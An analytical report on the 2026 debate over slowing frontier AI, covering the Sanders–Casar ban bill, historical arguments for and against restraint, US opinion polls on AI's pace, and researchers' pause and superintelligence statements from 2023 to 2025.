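# Should AI Be Slowed Down? Public Opinion, Researchers' Warnings and the Record of Past Technologies

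## The argument about slowing AI and what it rests on

The debate over slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether companies and governments should deliberately slow the improvement of the most capable AI models. These models, and the companies that build them, are usually called frontier AI. By late 2026 the dispute had reached the United States Congress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a law to slow advanced AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a much stricter bill. Safety experts warned that Amodei's version would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of any kind, Joey Cappelletti reported in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial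 superintelligence* (2026).

Much of the argument depends on history. Supporters of slowing AI say that most people want it and that leading researchers have warned of danger. Opponents answer that earlier technologies also caused alarm and harm but left people better off, so AI should go ahead. Supporters reply that social media and smartphones recently went ahead in the same way, and that this was a mistake.

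### The case for slowing

Sanders combined the popular and expert arguments for slowing AI in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September 2026. He said that the heads of the biggest AI companies publicly admit they do not fully understand their own systems and are losing control of them, so it is irresponsible to let them build more powerful ones. He also argued that the choice should not be theirs: "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." Some people in the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who was not speaking for the company, told the Associated Press that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

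The polls and the researchers' warnings support each other, because a poll alone cannot show that a danger is real, and a warning alone does not give anyone the right to decide for everybody else. But the public and the researchers may not fear the same thing. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll in which people in both political parties were concerned about jobs. Scholz worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Slower improvement might help with superintelligence but do little for a clerk whose job an existing model can do.

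### The reply from history

Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recounts that in the sixteenth century the Vicar of Croydon told his flock, "we must root out printing or printing will root us out". Such warnings now look quaint, and people who want AI to go ahead expect today's warnings to age the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Rikki Schlott (2026) grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think. But she argues that history is still a helpful guide when times feel unprecedented, and that it shows technology improves lives.

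In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, disease and much else. The argument rests on a broader case for technology. Andreessen wrote that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology, and that technology is the only lasting source because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. Andreessen credited the Green Revolution with solving starvation and vaccines with solving pandemics, and argued that more technology can also solve the problems technology creates. Andreessen also argued that most of the gain goes to the public, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture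 only about 2% of its economic value.

That last step is the strongest part of the argument because it holds even if some past technologies turned out badly. Delay plainly can do harm, since some patients will die before a late treatment reaches them. But Andreessen counts only the lives lost to delay and leaves out those it would save if extra time let engineers find a dangerous fault before release. The manifesto lists "existential risk" among the bad ideas that it says are behind a campaign against technology. It also treats the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe, as an enemy that "would have prevented virtually all progress". Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. The manifesto describes slowing it as perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

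A columnist for the technology news site 404 Media replied, in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, because most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. People can be glad of electricity and vaccines and still object to a particular product. The Brookings article takes a milder view of the same history. It argues that most inventions brought both good and bad results, and that regulators do best to focus on a technology's effects rather than on broad fears about the technology itself.

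### The social media rejoinder

Jonathan Haidt (2026), a social psychologist at New York University, told the TED conference in April that schools should never have let laptops and tablets spread without extensive testing, and that "we're about to do the exact same mistake with AI". In Haidt's account, social media companies took over children's social lives and harmed their mental health, makers of educational technology then took over their classrooms, and AI companies now want to supply their friends and therapists. Haidt would reverse the burden of proof, so that companies had to show a product was safe before children got it, as the makers of other dangerous consumer goods do. MIT's *Personal tech, social media, and the "decline of humanity"* (2026) reports that Haidt went further in a March lecture, saying that on current trends AI would speed up a decline in people's intelligence,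 happiness and competence.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argues that the harms of social media were predictable, although technology companies tend to describe them as unintended consequences that nobody could have foreseen. In a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, published as a transcript by the Singju Post, he said that companies were competing for attention, which would obviously reward shorter videos, more extreme content and the sexualisation of young people. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which says in *The Issues* that it is not against technology but that AI's "reckless rollout" could undermine the benefits.

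The rejoinder has force because the case is recent and because, unlike the vicar's story, it involves an alarm that its proponents say proved right. How far it proved right is disputed. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) begins with a disagreement between Haidt and Jeff Hancock. Haidt regards social media as one of the two leading drivers of a teenage mental health crisis, while Hancock regards it as one contributing factor among many, harmful to some teenagers and useful in a range of ways. Haidt also concedes in the TED talk that he has no proof that classroom screens caused the fall in test scores that followed them. Even on Haidt's reading, the lesson is about children and consumer products. A minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, or years of trials before a chatbot may act as a child's therapist, would not slow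 the improvement of frontier AI.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

That mismatch between evidence and remedy is common in the debate, partly because "slow down" covers several policies. Strictly speaking, a slowdown means continuing to develop AI but deliberately improving its capabilities more slowly. A coordinated slowdown that gives safety work time to keep up came to be called "pacing" in 2026. A pause temporarily stops a defined activity, such as training models above a set capability. A ban prohibits an activity indefinitely or until stated conditions are met.

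The Sanders–Casar bill shows how easily these are confused. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told Cappelletti, but the bill contains no slowdown in the strict sense. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would halt other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The halt has no fixed end date, so if Congress never got the agency running, it would in effect be a ban. The permanent ban may also cover more than the bill's title suggests, because it applies to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model might meet that test well before it outperformed the best humans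 at nearly everything.

Polls also make it easy to confuse concern about AI's pace with support for stopping it. The 64% in the Fortune report said that AI is developing too fast, whereas the 68% in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) backed a pause and a ban. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a law that sends people to prison for up to 20 years. Commentators also move in the other direction, from calls for a slowdown to milder proposals. Brad Carson's *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) opens with the call by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down, then asks Congress for compulsory incident reports, guaranteed access for independent auditors and binding standards for high-risk internal tests. A company could comply with all of these without slowing development.

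The companies have also promised to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling" of its models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. Sanders's office cites similar promises made by OpenAI and Meta in 2025, and complains that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

A slowdown, a pause and a permanent ban each need different evidence. A slowdown is worthwhile only if the extra time prevents more harm than the delay in benefits causes. A pause also needs a reason to stop at one point rather than another and an account of what will be different when work resumes. A permanent ban requires evidence that AI is too dangerous to build at any speed, which a history of technologies that merely arrived too early cannot provide. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" groups these policies together. But losing a cure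 forever is a much stronger objection to a ban than getting the same cure some months later is to a slowdown.

### Why a good record does not settle the matter

Even if technology has been very good for people overall, it may still have been right to slow some of it, because a positive total can include harmful inventions. If three inventions are worth +100, +40 and −20 on some scale, the total is +120, but it would have been +140 without the third.

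The inference also fails for a single technology that did more good than harm. Its net benefit is its total benefits minus its total harms, compared with what would have happened if it had never existed. But the technology might instead have arrived later or under different rules. Deciding whether to slow it requires comparing fast arrival with later arrival, which can lead to a different conclusion than comparing the technology with its absence.

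Suppose, for example, that a technology yields 10 units of benefit each year it is used. It also does 12 units of harm a year without safeguards, or 2 with them. If people release it immediately, they need five years to develop the safeguards. The table gives the totals over twenty years.

| | Benefits | Harms | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| Release five years later, with safeguards ready | 150 | 30 | 120 |
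| Release five years later, with safeguards still to be learned in use | 150 | 80 | 70 |

The technology is worth having in every row. Waiting is still the better choice in the second row, because it avoids 60 units of harm and gives up only 50 units of benefit. In the third row waiting is a serious mistake, since people learn nothing during the delay. If early harms were 8 units a year instead of 12, immediate release would be better even in the second row. The disagreement over slowing AI is therefore largely about how bad the early harms would be and whether people can learn to prevent them before wide use, and showing that technology was good overall doesn't settle either question.

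Another complication is that people did restrain many of the technologies in the record. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, accept that the net effect of a technology is rarely negative, but they credit this to laws, cultural norms and treaties, which absorb an early shock of destructive uses. Their example is nuclear physics, where the bomb came about a decade before civilian electricity, and no state has used the weapon in war in the eighty years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The pattern fits spectacles less well, and one example cannot establish a general law. But it does expose a gap in the optimists' argument, because a good outcome that restraint helped produce is not evidence that restraint was unnecessary.

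Conor McGlynn's *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026) draws on Lewis Mumford, a twentieth-century critic of technology, who complained that people credit benefits to technology itself but blame harms on misuse or accident. Judged that way, technology looks beneficial whatever happens. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame a device for everything that went wrong after it appeared.

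None of this shows that AI should be slowed. Some technologies came too fast, but AI may not be one of them, and if Andreessen is right about nuclear power, slowing a technology can also do great damage.

### Five questions for past technologies

General verdicts on technology are of so little use that each case needs to be considered separately. The same five questions apply to each case. Whether the answers also apply to AI is a question for later.

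1. How large were the benefits and the harms against the counterfactual? A comparison of before and after is not enough, because other things changed in the same years, and because a substitute might have done the same work with less damage.

2. Who bore them? Many harms are externalities, costs that fall on people who did not choose the activity causing them, like the smoke from a factory in its neighbours' lungs. (An externality can also be a benefit.) The Nordhaus figure that Andreessen cites concerns how the value of an invention divides between its creators and everyone else. It leaves open whether the people who were harmed were among those who gained, or whether anyone compensated them.

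3. How long did it take to recognise the harms? Extra time is useful for discovering a harm only if the harm shows itself within that time. If Tristan Harris is right that the incentives gave the harms of social media away in advance, then what was missing was the will to act, and a delay alone would have bought little.

4. Could people reverse the harms once they recognised them? A society can afford to learn by trial and error where it can withdraw a product and the injured recover. Where it cannot, a late discovery is worth much less, and the argument for caution at the start is stronger.

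5. Did anyone try to slow the technology, and what came of it? Restraint may fail because a rival carries on. The fear that China would continue while the United States held back is one of the main arguments against sweeping limits on AI, as Cappelletti notes. Sanders's answer is a precedent, the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan reached with Mikhail Gorbachev.

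## What polls find about the pace of AI

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about the speed of AI in 2026, and each time a clear majority said it was too fast and hardly anyone said it was too slow. The size of the majority varies with the question's wording, the date and who was asked. It is also weak evidence of which laws people would support or what they would give up for them.

### Is AI moving too fast?

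The 64% figure mentioned earlier comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. Besides the 64% who said "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast".

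Most people polled already said that AI was advancing too quickly before the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown earlier that month, so the call did not create that majority. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,005 registered voters from 23 to 26 January, and about six in ten said this about the use of AI. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives the exact figure as 59%. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center from 17 to 23 February, and 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly. The Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June found 65%.

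| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Chose no pace | "Too fast" among those who chose a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The last two columns show how much the results depend on whether undecided people are counted. Pew's 63% is a share of everyone surveyed, including the 16% who said they were not sure. Among the 84% who chose a pace, the share is 75% (63 ÷ 84). In the AP-NORC poll almost everyone chose a pace, so leaving out the rest raises the figure only from 64% to 65%. Counting only people who chose a pace widens the gap between the polls from one point to ten.

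A likely reason is that unsure people tend to say "about right" when a pollster does not give them the option of saying they don't know. The two polls with few undecided people also have the most "about right" answers. If all of Pew's undecided respondents had said "about right", that answer would have risen to 35%, close to Fox's 33%. This is only a guess, since the polls also differ in date, method and population. Still, the difference between the 75% and AP-NORC's 64% is not reliable evidence that opinion softened during the year.

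Small changes in the question matter too. When YouGov asked a similar question on 9–11 May, 71% said "too fast", six points more than in the poll it finished on 1 June. Three weeks is a short time for opinion to move that far, so wording or sampling error is a better explanation. Fox asked about the "use" of AI, which could bring to mind chatbots in schools or at work, whereas AP-NORC asked about its development. A voter could want schools to adopt chatbots more slowly but have no view on how fast new models should be developed.

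A third wording compares the pace of AI with people's expectations. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 51% said that AI was developing "faster than you expected", 38% said about as fast as expected, and 8% said not as fast. The 51% would include an enthusiast who was pleasantly surprised by the latest model. Because the figure measures surprise, it should not be averaged with those from the other wordings.

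Majorities in the main political groups say AI is moving too fast, although the gap between the parties varies by poll. It was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll and five in YouGov's, where 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly". Results by age also differ. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while Fox found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast.

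General worry about AI rose sharply between late 2022 and mid-2023 and then levelled off. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It reached 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Other measures have worsened more recently. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

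### Support for a slowdown, a pause or a ban

Polls show that most people who want AI slowed do not want it stopped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. The largest group, 47%, chose slowing down, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or were undecided. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that more than half of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

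Support for a pause looks much higher when people are asked about it on its own than when they must choose one policy from several. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose roughly the same policy. Opinion grew more worried in the year or so between the surveys, so timing cannot easily explain the lower figure, but the form of the question can. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development. Since the two shares add up to far more than 100%, many people must have backed both policies, and many of them would probably have chosen the milder one if asked to pick.

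Yes-or-no questions help politicians judge whether voters would tolerate a pause, while questions that offer several policies help them learn which one voters prefer. The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill is stronger evidence that voters would accept a halt than that most of them would prefer it to other policies.

Superintelligence is a partial exception to the preference for milder measures. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building it at all. Voters can oppose superintelligence and still want other AI development to continue, whereas the Quinnipiac option to stop covered all "powerful AI systems". They might also understand "superintelligence" differently, since one voter might imagine a better search engine and another a machine ruling the world.

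Many more people support rules for AI than support stopping it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed in early October, reports that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters favoured stricter government regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it tested. The institute is an advocacy group, but its result agrees with Quinnipiac's.

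A preference for rules can be reported as a preference about speed. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI, to manage its risks, and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes this as support for a slower pace, and a memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) repeats it under the heading "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development". To many people a careful approach probably does mean a slower one, but a company that doubled its testing staff and released models on the same schedule could also truthfully call its approach careful.

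### What people would give up

Majority support for slower AI means more if people still want it after considering the drawbacks. In some poll questions, the only drawback is slower progress, which people who already think AI is developing too fast would see as a benefit. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, 77% said that businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Quinnipiac's question similarly includes the phrase "even if it slows down AI development."

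Competition with China is a more serious test of public support for slowing AI, because it is the reason President Trump gives for refusing to slow down. In 2025, Change Research found majorities both for stricter rules at the expense of American companies' competitiveness and for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. From 3 to 7 April 2026, the firm asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and protecting the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

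How a pollster describes the danger from China can change the results. In a survey from about 2024, America's New Majority Project found that a plurality saw the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI as a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. The project concluded that mentioning the threat "can soften support for restrictions", though it added that rapid development remained a minority position. Unlike the Change Research question, which described a loss of national advantage, this one named a hostile rival and presented both options as risks to safety.

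Americans disagree about how important it is to lead in AI and about whether the United States is ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. Only 26% of people under 30 called it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. While 36% thought China was already more advanced, only 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. When a poll asks about giving up America's lead, respondents who believe China is ahead may think they would be giving up very little, or they may think the country has even less time to lose, but the polls don't measure which view they hold.

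Worry about jobs gives most of the public a reason to favour a slowdown. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Pew's June survey found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. It is less clear whether concern for economic growth favours a slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults called growing the economy a highly important aim for the government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten said the same of protecting workers. These aims would conflict if faster AI raised growth but cut jobs, as many economists of automation have feared, and respondents did not have to choose between them.

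A Politico poll that Draeger cites found 37% of respondents in favour of a new data centre, a large building that houses the computers AI runs on, in their area and 28% against. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Respondents presumably already knew that data centres use electricity, which suggests that stating a specific cost can make a large difference. None of the questions about slowing AI stated a specific drawback, such as a cancer drug arriving three years later or a pension growing less. Doing so might shrink the majority in favour of slowing AI, while describing the damage from a cyberattack that a slower release would have prevented might enlarge it.

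### Hope for the technology and worry about the pace

Polls suggest that many people who want AI slowed have not forgotten what technology did for them, contrary to what the historical argument for going ahead assumes. YouGov asked people whether they agreed with several statements by public figures, without naming the speakers. In the same poll, 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 65% agreed with a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. Two groups of that size must overlap, so at least 30% of Americans held both opinions. A smaller majority, 54%, agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as new technologies have throughout history.

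People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the 65% and 54% probably overstate the enthusiasm. Even so, other surveys show a similar mixture. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about their jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people were almost evenly divided over whether AI would do more good (43%) or more harm (45%) in health care, but in education 64% expected more harm and 27% more good. Pew found that 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. People in these surveys judge AI by its particular uses, as the Brookings article recommends that regulators do.

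Most respondents also do not accept the most extreme warnings. Only 22% in the YouGov poll agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results are compatible, because Yudkowsky's statement treats everyone's death as certain if superintelligence is built, while Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that could happen. A person who put the chance at 5% could sensibly disagree with Yudkowsky and still be very concerned. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

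The public's fears overlap with the researchers', but the public gives more weight to jobs and to human misuse. Slowing the development of the most capable models would address part of the worry about misuse, since a more capable model can help a criminal do more damage, but it would not prevent misuse of the models that already exist.

### From majority opinion to policy

Campaigners use these findings to argue that the public should decide the pace of AI. They say that AI will affect everybody, including people who never chose to use it, but a few companies decide how quickly it improves. Nobody elected those companies' leaders, and in Quinnipiac's September poll 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them. They also argue that a democracy is entitled to set limits when a private activity puts risks on everyone else, and that the public has already said it wants AI to develop more slowly.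 Some researchers have gone further and made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence.

The argument is strong because agreement crosses party lines. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the lack of partisan polarisation on AI "particularly striking" when Americans are divided over almost everything else. The majority includes Republicans, even though their president opposes a slowdown, so it is less likely to vanish with the next election than a majority from only one party.

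Majority support for slowing AI doesn't by itself show that the government should slow it. One difficulty is that many respondents know little about the subject. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34% said they knew just some about AI and 19% hardly anything. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the worry, though, since 50% of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who claimed to know hardly anything. Those who claimed to know a great deal were also more excited, by 44% to 12%. There were only about 200 people in that group, and they rated their own knowledge, so the exact figures are shaky, but nothing in them suggests that learning about AI makes people less worried.

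Voters can decide how much risk they will accept for how much benefit without understanding how a model works, but they need expert help to decide which rule would reduce the risk. Polls should therefore carry more weight on the aim of policy than on its details, and a question about a training limit or a licensing scheme mainly measures how respondents feel about the aim.

People can also easily hold an opinion that would never decide their vote. 商傳媒 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks AI is important, believes it is not the issue most Americans care about most, and should not be. The 84% who called AI a threat to workers exceeded the 74% who said so of competition from foreign workers and the 60% who said so of illegal immigration, but a threat to workers may still matter less to a voter than the price of food. AI's low priority helps explain why Congress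 had passed no law regulating it by October. It also suggests that opinion could change quickly once the parties take opposite sides and give their supporters a cue, though it is no reason to think the majority is mistaken. However, Balara (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News in May that federal regulation of AI was extremely or very urgent.

About half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Gottfried and colleagues, even though the public thinks AI is moving too fast. People can use today's chatbot and still want the next one to take longer, just as a driver can want a lower speed limit, though some economists would trust the behaviour over the survey answer. One person who stops using a chatbot has no effect on the pace of development and may fall behind colleagues who carry on. Some use is also hardly a choice, since 60%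 of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Concern did not fall as use grew. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed its question in between, while the share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%.

Sponsorship alone does not explain the wide concern about AI that polls find. Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac, which do not campaign for tighter control of AI, all found it, as did Fox, which employs a Democratic and a Republican firm together. Some other sponsors do have a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and Public Citizen all want tighter control and publicise the figures that favour it, and America's New Majority Project published its finding about China with advice on how to use the data. Sponsorship matters more in questions about named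 policies, where the choice of alternatives can move support from a third of the public to two-thirds.

American polls also have limited authority outside America. Sanders said that people throughout the world must decide the future of AI, but these surveys asked only American adults, and the models will affect people in many other countries. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain as well, but Britain is only one more country, and its political culture is similar. People in a poorer country who have no doctor nearby might reasonably want a medical chatbot sooner, and most Americans' preference for a slower pace is no reason for them to wait.

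Finally, two-thirds of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Campaigners can answer that this is a reason to build a better regulator, and that Americans trust companies only slightly more, since about six in ten adults in the same survey were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. There is agreement that somebody should slow AI down, but not about who should do it. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, the largest group, 28%, chose the technology industry, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

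## Researchers' calls to pause or ban, 2023 to 2025

Campaigners for a slowdown rely on polls and on warnings from the scientists who build and study AI. In March 2023 some of the best-known researchers asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. By October 2025 many of the same people wanted a ban on superintelligence until the public accepted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Other equally distinguished researchers refused to sign either appeal.

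### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Under the proposal, companies could keep selling existing models and most AI research could continue. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outsiders, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

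The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and eventually machines that might replace people, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to take these risks. OpenAI had itself written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power used to build new models, and the signatories said that point had come.

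Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind modern AI, advised the institute on the text and signed it, as did Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and eventually more than 31,000 others also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that some early names were false because people had maliciously added them before the institute improved its checks. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, did not sign. He still worked for Google at the time, and after leaving he said that if Americans stopped working on AI, the Chinese would not.

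OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were up.

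A company that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others. The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. It hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure, but it had no way to get them to commit.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories. Time reported that the heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed.

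The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was much easier for a company to sign than the pause letter because it committed nobody to doing anything. Its stated aims were to make it easier to voice concern and to show how many experts were concerned, and it achieved both. After May 2023 it was hard to treat extinction as a worry only of outsiders, since people building the technology had signed the statement. But the signatories had agreed only that the danger deserved attention, and they could still disagree completely about whether to slow down.

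### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Its introduction states that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but lists dangers ranging from people losing their economic usefulness and freedom to national security risks and human extinction.

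Hinton signed this time, as did Bengio and Russell. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists five Nobel laureates, as well as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute had collected about 134,000 signatures by 2026, although that count is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of scientific opinion.

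| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

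Several signatories argued that a ban would sacrifice few benefits, because specialised AI tools could cure diseases and solve practical problems without superintelligence. If they are right, much of Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay does not apply to this ban. But nobody knows how much superintelligence would improve medicine, and the companies trying to build it expect the improvement to be enormous.

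No leading AI company gave up that goal in response. Two weeks after the launch, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who had signed the extinction statement. Compliance is also hard to define before anyone is close to superintelligence, since a company can train ever more capable models and say that none of them is superintelligent. The Sanders–Casar bill later adopted the idea of a prohibition but dropped the conditions for lifting it. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio also backed a less drastic measure, joining an open letter that called for an international AI regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

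### From a deadline to conditions

A fixed-length pause can end before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it. The institute conceded in 2023 that its regulatory proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said the pause could at least build the political will for them. The 2025 statement avoids this difficulty by setting no end date. Developers would have to satisfy its conditions first, however long that took.

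The organisers also changed which systems companies must not build. The 2023 demand covered any system more powerful than the best existing model, so compliance would have interrupted work at once. The 2025 demand covered a kind of system that did not yet exist, so companies could continue for the time being. The later demand is much stricter about what companies may eventually build, but looser about the present speed of development. Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the prohibition would be permanent if scientists never agreed.

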